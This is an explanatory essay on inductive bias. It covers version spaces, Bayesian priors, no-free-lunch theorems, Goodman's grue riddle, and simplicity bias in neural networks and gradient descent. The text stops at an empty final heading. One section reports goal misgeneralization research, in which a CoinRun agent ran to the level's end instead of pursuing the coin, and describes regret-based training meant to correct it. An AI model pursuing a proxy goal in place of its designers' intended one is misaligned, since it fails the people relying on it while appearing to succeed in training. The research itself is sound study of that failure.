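# How inductive bias picks one concept among those that fit the data, and whether the pick matches human categories

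## Why examples alone cannot fix a concept

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one concept to another when both fit the examples equally well. A concept, also called a hypothesis, here means a rule that determines whether any possible item belongs to a category, including items nobody has seen yet. The learner may be a child working out which animals count as dogs, a chemist with a table of measurements, or a computer program that sorts photographs. In each case the examples are limited, and many concepts agree on all of them but disagree about other items, so the learner needs something besides the examples to choose among them.

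David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting past regularities to continue, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a harder version of the question in the 1950s. Machine learning made the problem practical. A program can classify every training example correctly and still have learned a different category from the one its makers meant, and they may not notice until an item comes up that belongs to only one of the two categories.

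### Eight fruits and 256 concepts

The difficulty appears even in a small world where every fruit is red or green, round or long, and small or large, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of fruit. A concept of "apple" divides the eight kinds into apples and the rest, which we can call pears, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Most of them have no short name, such as the concept that covers only the small red long fruit and the large green round fruit.

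A learner now sees four labeled fruits. The small and large red round ones are apples, and the small and large green long ones are pears. The version space is the set of concepts the learner can represent that fit every example so far. If the learner can represent all 256 concepts, each label halves the version space, so four labels leave 16. These 16 are observationally equivalent, meaning they assign the same labels to all the training data, though they may differ on other inputs.

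Four kinds of fruit remain unseen (red long and green round, each in two sizes), and the 16 surviving concepts are the 16 ways of dividing those four into apples and pears. The small green round fruit is an apple under 8 of these concepts and a pear under the other 8, and the other three kinds split the same way. A majority vote among the concepts would therefore tie on every unseen fruit. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, concluding that without some bias, a learner can do no better than guess about items it has not seen. Riddle (1999) explains to students that a learner with no prior assumptions about the concept has no rational basis for classifying anything new.

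A fifth label doesn't help the unbiased learner predict the remaining ones. If the small green round fruit turns out to be an apple, eight concepts still fit, and only four of them count the *large* green round fruit as an apple. The learner can settle on one concept only after seeing all eight fruits, when there is nothing left to predict. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible items, k possible labels and m items already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and for any unseen item exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign it each label. Before the fifth label, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 4, so 16 concepts fit, and eight of them assign each label to any given unseen fruit.

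### What a prior adds

People who see the four fruits favour some of the 16 concepts that fit over others. They think of colour or shape, and hardly anyone thinks of "round, unless it is green and small", although that fits too. Four of the 16 concepts ignore size, and these are a good sample of how the concepts disagree.

| Concept of "apple" | Red round (seen) | Green long (seen) | Green round | Red long | Prior |
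|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | apple | pear | pear | apple | 0.2 |
| round | apple | pear | apple | pear | 0.6 |
| red and round | apple | pear | pear | pear | 0.1 |
| red or round | apple | pear | apple | apple | 0.1 |

A separating test is an input that belongs to one of two observationally equivalent concepts but not the other. A green round fruit is a separating test for "red" and "round", but not for "round" and "red or round", because it belongs to both. To separate that pair, the learner needs a red long fruit.

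The last column holds the prior, the weight that this particular learner gives each concept before it sees the examples. Bayes' rule turns such weights into new ones once the data are in. Writing h for a concept and D for the observed labels, the rule is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the concepts h′ that the learner considers. P(D | h) is the probability of those labels if h is the true concept. With noise-free labels it is 1 for a concept that fits and 0 for one that doesn't, so all the rule does here is strike out the misfits and scale up the rest until they sum to 1. All four concepts in the table fit, and their weights already sum to 1, so they stay at 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A learner that had begun with half its weight on misfits such as "green" or "small", and 0.1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 on these four, would arrive at the same place.

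To find the probability that a fruit it has never seen is an apple, the learner adds the weights of the concepts that include that fruit. A green round fruit is an apple under "round" and under "red or round", so its probability of being an apple is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A red long fruit is an apple under "red" and under "red or round", so its probability is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The difference between 0.7 and 0.3 comes from the weights, not the examples. A second learner with the weights for "red" and "round" swapped would get 0.3 and 0.7 from the same four examples.

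Nor does more of the same evidence help. Let the learner see a thousand further red round apples and green long pears. Each one has probability 1 under all four concepts, so Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by the same number and then divides it out again. The learner would be just as sure of "round" after the thousandth fruit as after the fourth. (This assumes that whoever picked the fruits did so without regard to the concept. A learner that takes the apples to be a sample drawn from the category can learn something from repetition, by what psychologists call the size principle.)

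A single fruit on which the concepts disagree can rule some of them out, which the thousand could not. If a green round fruit turns out to be an apple, it rules out "red" and "red and round". The probability of "round" rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and that of "red or round" to about 0.14. The probability that a red long fruit is an apple falls from 0.3 to about 0.14. If the learner then sees a red long fruit that is a pear, only "round" is left.

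Having a prior isn't enough. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who tries to stay neutral by spreading the prior evenly over all possible functions. After the data arrive, the weight is spread evenly over the functions that fit, and the prediction for any unseen item is as even as it was at the start. In the fruit world, every new fruit gets a probability of one half, the same tie that Mitchell describes.

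### Hard and soft bias

The learner in the table has two kinds of bias. It ranks four concepts, which is a soft bias because it can still represent the lower-ranked ones. It also gives the other 252 concepts zero weight, which is a hard bias and has the same effect as being unable to represent them. Bayes' rule multiplies a concept's prior weight by the likelihood of the evidence, so no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero.

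The textbook case of a hard bias is candidate elimination, an early algorithm that updates the version space with each new label. Riddle notes that it could generalize beyond its training examples only because it assumed that the target was a conjunction, a list of required feature values such as "red and round". The fruit world has 27 such lists, because each of the three features can be required to take one value, required to take the other, or allowed to take either. Adding the concept that covers nothing gives 28 of the 256 possible concepts.

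A hard bias like this restriction can narrow the choice of concept a great deal without settling it. Suppose this learner has seen the two red round apples and only the small green long pear. Three conjunctions fit: "red", "round" and "red and round". All three classify the large green long fruit as a pear, so the learner can predict that label with confidence, whereas the unrestricted learner still has 32 concepts, half of which make it a pear and half an apple. Seeing the large pear rules out none of the three conjunctions, and they still disagree about green round fruit and red long fruit.

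A learner that considers only conjunctions can also fail permanently. Suppose the true concept is "red or round", which no conjunction expresses. A green round apple forces the learner to drop any requirement about colour, and a red long apple forces it to drop any requirement about shape. What remains also covers the green long pears, so no conjunction fits the data and the version space is empty. The learner in the table gave "red or round" a weight of only 0.1, but the same two fruits would raise that weight to 0.14 and then to 1, so it would learn the right concept.

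This looks like a good argument for soft biases, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) take roughly this position in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They favour a learner that can represent a wide variety of functions but prefers simple ones, and they report that flexible models with a penalty on complicated solutions work with both small and large datasets. But a small set of allowed concepts comes with a mathematical guarantee that error on new data will be close to error on the training data, though not that either will be low. A learner with a soft preference over a very large set can always fit the training data, but, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, it has no guarantee about new data unless the preference suits the problem.

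### No free lunch, and what it leaves open

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a family of results, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems, showing that no preference suits every problem under a particular way of averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the simplest version with a world the same size as the fruit one. It contains bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and each kind is labelled tasty or not. Suppose a training sample leaves out at least one kind, and a learner's error is the share of left-out kinds that it labels wrongly. Averaged over all possible true labellings, with equal weight for each, that error is exactly one half for every learner.

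In the fruit example, the four labels leave 16 possible ways to classify the four unseen kinds. A learner that settles on "round" gets all four right in one case, one wrong in four cases, two wrong in six cases, three wrong in four cases and all four wrong in one case. A learner that always gives the opposite answer has the same record, and so does one that chooses its answers by coin toss and keeps them.

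This result depends entirely on giving every labelling the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, observe that this amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a fair coin toss, however many examples one has seen. Under that assumption learning is impossible, so all methods do equally badly. The result therefore doesn't show that all learning methods are equally good, although people often read it that way. Wolpert himself wrote that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice.

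Evidence suggests that the actual world is not like that. Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. Almost no random string has a description much shorter than itself. By the standard bound, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The researchers trained neural networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the compressed labels and the network needed to recover them together took up far less space than a plain list of the labels. For the photographs, this let the researchers reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn evenly from all possible ones.

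Wolpert argued that anyone who replies that the world favours their method must formally justify that belief, and that there are as many ways for the world to favour a rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof, because weighting all learning problems evenly needs justification just as much, and Wolpert never gave one. They also doubt that assigning objective probabilities to whole learning problems is meaningful. They keep a weaker claim, which involves no averaging, that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. That claim seems right, and it is enough for the argument about concepts.

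Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, a learner does well to the extent that it favors the functions that actually occur. Even cross-validation, which holds back some data and keeps whichever method predicts it best, helps only if some functions are more likely than others.

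Children and trained networks plainly get some of their bias from experience, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner can't get all of it that way, because the same count applies one level up. Suppose a learner solves many problems and sees the complete true function for each. If every sequence of functions is equally likely, the earlier ones carry no information about the next. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature in an infinite population is wired to compute some function and survives each day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, every survivor is right about those three inputs. But if the first population was an even mix of all functions, the survival rate on the fourth day is no better than chance. So selection can only sharpen a bias that already exists. This also limits what we can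 conclude from the compression results, since they concern datasets that people have already collected, and expecting the next one to be similar is another induction.

Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate concepts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald avoid the problem by arguing that we can fairly expect these methods only to do as well as possible relative to that set. Whoever picks the set must then justify it for the problem at hand, for example from what they know about fruit.

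### Grue

Goodman's riddle challenges the idea that we can justify choosing one concept over another because it is simpler. For example, "round" seems simpler than "round, unless it is green and small".

Suppose every emerald examined before some future time t is green. That seems to support "all emeralds are green". But Goodman introduces another predicate, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry defines it, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore also grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The next emerald first examined after t will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is, but nobody can run that test before t.

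Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which other words are taken as basic. Most people first object to grue because its definition mentions a time, and Rudolf Carnap proposed a similar restriction in 1947, that predicates fit for induction should not refer to particular times or places. But let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before t and are blue, and to things that are not examined before t and are green. Defining grue and bleen in English requires a clause about t, but somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need the same kind of clause to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that this also affects which hypothesis is simpler. For that speaker, "all emeralds are grue" is the short hypothesis,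 and ours is the longer one, that emeralds are grue up to a date and bleen from then on.

The same trick works on the fruits without any mention of time. Suppose we call a fruit "matched" if it is red and round or green and long. Colour, size and matching identify each of the eight fruits just as well as colour, size and shape do, but "round" now becomes "red and matched, or green and unmatched", which is not a conjunction. When the conjunction learner gets the same four examples in this vocabulary, only two concepts survive, "red" and "red and matched", and both classify a green round fruit as a pear. Three concepts survived in the old vocabulary, and they disagreed about green round fruit. The data and the restriction to conjunctions are the same in both cases, so the change of vocabulary alone removed the disagreement.

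Goodman's own solution relies on the history of people's predictions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983, first published in 1955), Goodman says of regularities that "you can find them anywhere", and asks which ones people actually project onto new cases. People have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses conflict and have the same record of success, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible (fit for predicting new cases) if it has some positive instances, no negative ones and some cases still to check, and if it overrides every rival that also meets those three conditions. Goodman thus bases valid induction on how we use language.

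Entrenchment is a plausible description of what people do, but it does not show that green was the *right* choice. By the same rule, a community that had always talked of grue would be correct to go on projecting grue. Howard Kahane argued by counterexample in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that entrenchment does not even solve the riddle Goodman set. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, reports that no solution has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman's book. Scorzato adds the further difficulty that anyone can shorten any theory, however strange, to "Ξ = 0" by bundling all its hypotheses into one new symbol Ξ.

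Scorzato thinks measurement offers a way out. A theory has to list the quantities assumed to be directly measurable, and a direct measurement should yield a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. He argues that contrived quantities like Ξ generally fail this condition, so theories can be compared by their shortest formulations in terms that meet it. The idea is attractive, and it fits the sense that one can't tell that something is grue just by looking. He aims only to describe how scientists choose between theories, not to show that their choices will succeed. On his own account, the list of measurable quantities is one of the theory's assumptions.

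For the study of learners, the riddle means that calling a learner's choice simple does not explain it until someone has found out, independently of that choice, which descriptions are short for that learner. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior is a preference for short descriptions in *some* code, because one can always assign the shortest code words to the concepts with the most weight. The learner in the table could write "round" in one bit, "red" in three and the other two concepts in four bits each, and then truthfully claim to prefer simple concepts. With a neural network, researchers can at least try to measure which descriptions are short.

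## What makes a neural network prefer one fitting function to another

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed curve called an activation function. The last layer gives an output, such as a score for "apple". Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that bring the outputs on the training examples closer to the right labels. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), works out from a small batch of examples how the error changes with each weight, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

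Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so a huge number of weight settings fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on new inputs. Which setting training reaches depends on the architecture (the arrangement of layers and activation functions), the initial weights, the optimiser (SGD or one of its variants), the training data and any earlier training on other data, rather than on a prior that someone has written down.

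### From weights to functions

We can work out the prior of a very small network by hand. We code each fruit from the earlier example with two numbers, x₁ = 1 for red and 0 for green, and x₂ = 1 for round and 0 for long. The network classifies a fruit as an apple if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. We draw the two weights independently from a bell curve centred on zero.

In a quarter of draws both weights are positive, and any fruit that is red or round counts as an apple. In another quarter both are negative, and nothing counts as an apple. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, a long red fruit counts as an apple and a round green one as a pear, while the label of a round red fruit depends on which weight has the larger absolute value. So that quarter of draws splits evenly between "red" and "red but not round". The last quarter splits evenly between "round" and "round but not red" for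 the same reason.

| Concept of "apple" | Share of random weights | Share among weights that fit the four labelled fruits |
|---|---|---|
| red or round | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| red | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| round | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| red and round | 0 | 0 |
| nothing, red but not round, round but not red | 1/2 | 0 |

This architecture has a hard bias against "red and round", which it can't represent, and a soft bias towards "red or round", which comes up twice as often as "red". Given the four labelled fruits, the network assigns a probability of 3/4 that a green round fruit is an apple.

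Researchers call the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes the parameter-function map. The prior P(f) of a function f is the probability that random weights produce it. For larger networks nobody can list the cases by hand, but Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a general bound on such maps:

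P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning uses the earlier point that any prior corresponds to a code. Given a description of the network and of how we draw the weights, we could in principle work out that code. A function that comes up once in 1,024 draws would get a code word of about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Its shortest description therefore can't be much longer than 10 bits plus the bits needed to describe the network. So a function with no short description can't come up often.

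The bound is only an upper limit on how often a network produces a function, so a function with a short description may still be rare. The bound also does not prove that a network favours any function, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that produced every function equally often would satisfy it too. Finding out whether real networks are biased requires experiments.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

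Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network small enough for them to count how often random weights produced each function. It took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave one output, also 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 40 units each, with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They checked that the network could express almost all of the functions, then drew random weights up to 10¹⁰ times and recorded which function each draw produced.

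A few functions appeared again and again in the 10¹⁰ draws. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would practically never appear twice. The counts closely matched a formula with no adjustable parameters, in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). By that formula, the most common function takes up about 1% of all draws, and the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect.

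To test whether the common functions were simple, the researchers wrote each function as its string of 128 outputs and measured how well the string compressed with Lempel-Ziv, a method that looks for repeated patterns. All of the high-probability functions had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for it and with measures of how readily its output changes when an input changes. The measures agreed only roughly with one another, and the researchers left open which best captures the regularities of real data.

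This showed a bias towards simplicity, but not that the bias makes networks predict well. Testing that meant changing the bias and seeing how the predictions changed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using a different activation function, an S-shaped curve called tanh. With tanh, drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias. They used the same seven inputs, a network with ten layers, and bell curves with standard deviations from 1 to 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64.

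About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set. When the target function was simple, the network with standard deviation 1, which had the stronger bias toward simple functions, made far fewer errors than the one with standard deviation 8. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. When they were wrong, the strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased one usually learned a more complex function.

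A modest weakening of the bias does so much damage because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity K. If the prior of each function halves with each extra bit, every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat spread like this for standard deviation 1. If the prior fell only as fast as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 would together outweigh those of complexity 20 by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. At standard deviation 8, the simplest functions still had about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

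The training data then narrow the choice, because a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has a chance of only 0.9⁶⁴, about 0.1%, of fitting 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. The result matched the main trends in what the trained networks learned, across different targets and training set sizes.

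They also tested a hard limit by excluding every function above a set complexity. As the limit rose past the target's complexity, error grew steadily for a learner that picked at random among the remaining functions that fit the data, but hardly changed for the strongly biased network. This is good evidence for Goldblum and colleagues' view that a learner can do well with a very large set of concepts if its soft bias is strong enough and suits the data.

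The evidence from real images is less direct, because the problems are too large for anyone to calculate the full prior. On the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, a wider spread of initial weights again led to worse predictions.

An architecture also limits what a network can compute outside its training range. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever, so a network with one input must eventually continue in a straight line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a ReLU network with ten units on x² between −1 and 4, where its error was at most 0.27. If the network continued from x = 4 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, it would give 64 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. People who see the same points may well think of the parabola, but no ReLU network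 of finite size can represent it over all numbers.

### Random search against gradient descent

The bias described so far comes from the architecture and the random weights. Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent adds. Some think that, like random search, it mostly finds whichever fitting functions correspond to the largest share of possible weight settings. Others think it favours particular functions that random search would seldom find.

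In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each problem and counted how often training arrived at each function, identified by the labels it gave to a fixed set of test inputs. They then estimated how often random weights would give the same function, counting only weights that fit the training data. For this estimate they used Gaussian processes, a mathematical approximation of random networks that becomes exact when the layers are infinitely wide. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, optimisers and datasets, even though the probabilities of the fitting functions varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of bias, though they found that batch size and choice of optimiser made small, measurable differences.

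Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this approximation doesn't apply to networks of practical size. A more literal test is to draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data, which Chiang and colleagues called Guess and Check. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), they reported that networks found this way predicted about as well as networks trained by SGD when both fitted the training data by the same margin.

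Peleg and Hein repeated the test and traced this result to the initial weights. They used SGD and random search to find 2,000 small image classifiers each, all of which correctly labelled 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and random search 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The original weights were so large that the measured error was almost zero as soon as every training label was right. This left SGD almost no gradient to follow, so it stopped with the boundary between the digits very close to some of the training images. Random search didn't improve with standard weights, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number doesn't change which label the network outputs.

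In these experiments, the functions that SGD found took up only a small part of the weight settings that fit the data. Wider layers made SGD better and left random search about the same, which points to a bias from SGD. Extra layers made both worse, which points to the architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network built by multiplying matrices. They proved a similar result about width, that random search predicts worse as width grows and gradient descent beats it. But they also proved that random search improves with depth, so the explanation differs for width and depth even in this simple model.

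All the Guess and Check experiments used very small training sets, because the number of random guesses needed to fit the data grows exponentially with the number of examples. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that studies favouring SGD had used up to 32 examples, while a study by Yang and colleagues that favoured random sampling had used far more. They used a method from physics to examine the sizes in between. It moves randomly through the possible weight settings and adds a penalty to a combination of training and test accuracy each time that combination recurs. Once all combinations occur equally often, the accumulated penalties show how many weight settings produce each one. They applied the method to networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient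 descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

This is the most plausible reconciliation so far, though 600 images is a small training set and ordinary networks don't have two-valued weights. Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats the "volume hypothesis" as a claim about the kinds of network that gradient descent produces, whereas Pakman and colleagues define it as a claim about how many of the networks that fit the data predict well. They add that "predicts well" depends on the chosen test, so a bias towards simplicity is the more basic explanation.

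All these studies tested networks on new examples of the same kind as the training data. This choice of test matters a good deal for concepts, because two concepts that nearly always agree on such examples get nearly the same score, even if they give opposite answers on a test that separates them.

### Two features that predict equally well

A model with two weights shows how gradient descent chooses between such concepts. Suppose that every training object has a shape signal z and a colour signal that always agrees with it but is three times as strong. The input is (z, 3z) and the target is z. A linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which on this data equals (w₁ + 3w₂)z, so it fits perfectly whenever

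w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

The weights (1, 0) use only shape, and the weights (0, 1/3) use only colour. Infinitely many other pairs use both, and all these pairs fit the data equally well.

Half the squared error on one example is ½(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²z². Its slope is (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)z² with respect to w₁ and 3(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)z² with respect to w₂, so every step of gradient descent moves w₂ three times as far as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ = 3w₁ throughout training. A perfect fit requires w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, which becomes 10w₁ = 1, so training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3.

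For an object whose colour contradicts its shape, with input (1, −3), the output is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.8, so the model follows colour. The colour signal is three times as strong as the shape signal but has nine times the influence, because its weight and its input are both three times as large in magnitude. In general, if the shape signal has strength s and the colour signal strength c, the output on an object with shape +1 and colour −1 is (s² − c²)/(s² + c²).

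Rescaling the features can switch the model from classifying by shape to classifying by colour, even though a change of units adds no information about the labels. If the input is (3z, z), training ends at weights (0.3, 0.1), and the output on the conflicting object (3, −1) is +0.8. If the two features are equally strong, the output is zero and the model has no preference.

The initial weights can override this preference. Suppose training on the original data starts at (0.6, −0.2). Every training output is then 0.6z − 0.6z = 0, the same as with zero weights. Gradient descent again adds (0.1, 0.3) and ends at (0.7, 0.1). On the conflicting object the output is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the model follows shape.

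The optimiser also affects which function the network learns. Adam, a variant of SGD, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. Here that cancels the factor of three, so both weights move equally far and training from zero ends at (0.25, 0.25). The output on the conflicting object is −0.5, so the network still follows colour, but less strongly.

We can also settle the dispute about random search for this model. If we draw both weights from a standard bell curve and keep only pairs that fit almost exactly, the outputs on the conflicting object average −0.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.9. About two thirds of the remaining models therefore follow colour and one third follow shape. Gradient descent gives exactly the same distribution if its starting weights come from the same bell curve, because it changes only the combination of weights that affects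 the outputs on the training data. It follows colour every time only when the weights start at or very near zero. The two methods no longer match exactly in a network with several layers, so the disagreement between Mingard's group and Peleg and Hein can still arise there.

### Predictive features and available features

The first version of this model relied on colour because colour was more available, meaning easier to extract from the input, though it predicted the target no better than shape did. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which they could vary availability and reliability separately. Each item had two hidden features. One predicted the label more reliably, and the other was more available, for instance because its signal was larger. They measured whether a trained model relied on the more available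 feature more than its reliability warranted.

Linear models were relatively unbiased. Adding a single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias towards the easier feature, and a theory of how very wide networks train can explain this bias. Changing the availability of features in natural images also changes how much ordinary image networks rely on shortcuts.

The result for linear models does not contradict the derivation above, because the two situations differ. In the experiments one feature was more reliable, so the training data favoured a particular weighting, which a linear model can find. In the derivation both features were perfectly reliable, so the data did not favour any weighting. The finding about hidden layers is more troubling, since it means a network may rely on the easier feature even when the data give some reason not to.

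More recent work on language models suggests that availability also depends on the network. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small models on seven collections of text, computer code and mathematics, changing only the activation functions. Even among standard choices, ReLU did better on mathematics, while GELU, a smoother curve, did better on ordinary language and code. The researchers then adapted the curves' shapes to one collection, froze them and used them to train new models from scratch. The frozen curves, described by only 128 numbers, improved results on the collection they came from in every case. Curves adapted to mathematics generally made models worse at language than standard ones did. Teney and colleagues conclude that the right curves make good solutions easier for gradient descent to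 reach. Their models had at most 120 million weights, and they don't know whether the gains persist in much larger ones.

### How many separating tests it takes

The training data can override any of these soft biases if it includes objects that separate the candidate functions. Suppose that in the two-feature model a small share p of the training objects have contradictory colours, with input (z, −3z) and target z. Only the weights (1, 0) then fit all the training data, so in principle one such object is enough to override the bias.

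In practice the correction can be very slow. The model first fits the ordinary objects, reaching about (0.1, 0.3), and after that only the rare contradictory objects push it towards shape. If these make up 1% of the data, gradient descent reduces the model's reliance on colour about 280 times more slowly than it fitted the ordinary objects. At 10%, it is about 29 times slower. Training that stops when the average error looks small may therefore leave the model with the wrong concept.

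The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, with no labels and only a reward when the character reached the coin. The program generated many different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the end of the level" earned the same reward throughout training.

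Moving the coin made it possible to tell the two goals apart. The agent still avoided obstacles and jumped gaps skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Availability is a natural explanation, since an agent can learn to keep moving right without learning to recognise a coin, but the experiment doesn't establish this as the cause.

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin was placed at random, and tested them all on levels where the coin was always placed at random. They counted runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of random-coin levels in training rose, and even a share of a few per cent helped. So the original agent could have learned about coins, but its training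 levels did not require it to.

Training designers may not know which levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find them automatically. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that always runs to the end has no regret on ordinary levels, because it collects the coin there anyway, but it has large regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere. A method that keeps choosing levels with high regret will therefore show the agent more and more of these levels, which raises p in the two-feature model during training. In grid-based games, agents trained this way were more likely to pursue the intended goal than agents trained on a fixed random mixture, though the method did not succeed in every case. The method still needs a source that can produce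 such levels and a score based on collecting the coin, not on reaching the end.

### The training task and earlier training

The same examples can also lead to different rules when the training task changes. English speakers turn "The man is tired" into "Is the man tired?" One rule that fits is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Given "The man who can sing is tired," the first rule produces "Can the man who sing is tired?" and the second produces "Is the man who can sing tired?" Futrell and Mahowald (2026) recount in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that networks trained in 2018 to turn statements into questions learned the rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data to predict each next word of the text, and these models followed the structure of the sentence. Sentence structure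 helps a network predict the whole text, not just form questions, which may be why the structural rule becomes easier to learn.

Pretraining, or training on a large general dataset before a smaller specific one, works partly through the initial weights. In the two-feature model, starting at (0.6, −0.2) led to shape and starting at zero led to colour. If an earlier task had left the weights at (0.6, −0.2), the model would fit the new training data just as well as if it had started at zero, but it would classify the conflicting object by shape instead of colour. Real pretraining also builds the features themselves, so it can make a feature such as shape far easier to extract than it would be from raw pixels.

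Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, review evidence that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from networks trained from scratch, which often rely on shallow rules and fail to combine familiar parts in new ways. With suitable pretraining, especially on many small learning problems in succession, networks can learn rules from a few examples in ways that researchers once thought required built-in symbols. But large language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns a language from roughly 10 to 100 million, and Griffiths and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the models don't start with human biases. A pretrained model can thus acquire a human-like bias in a very different way from people, so human-like behaviour on one test is weak evidence that the model will behave like a person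 on another.

### Simple for a network and simple for a person

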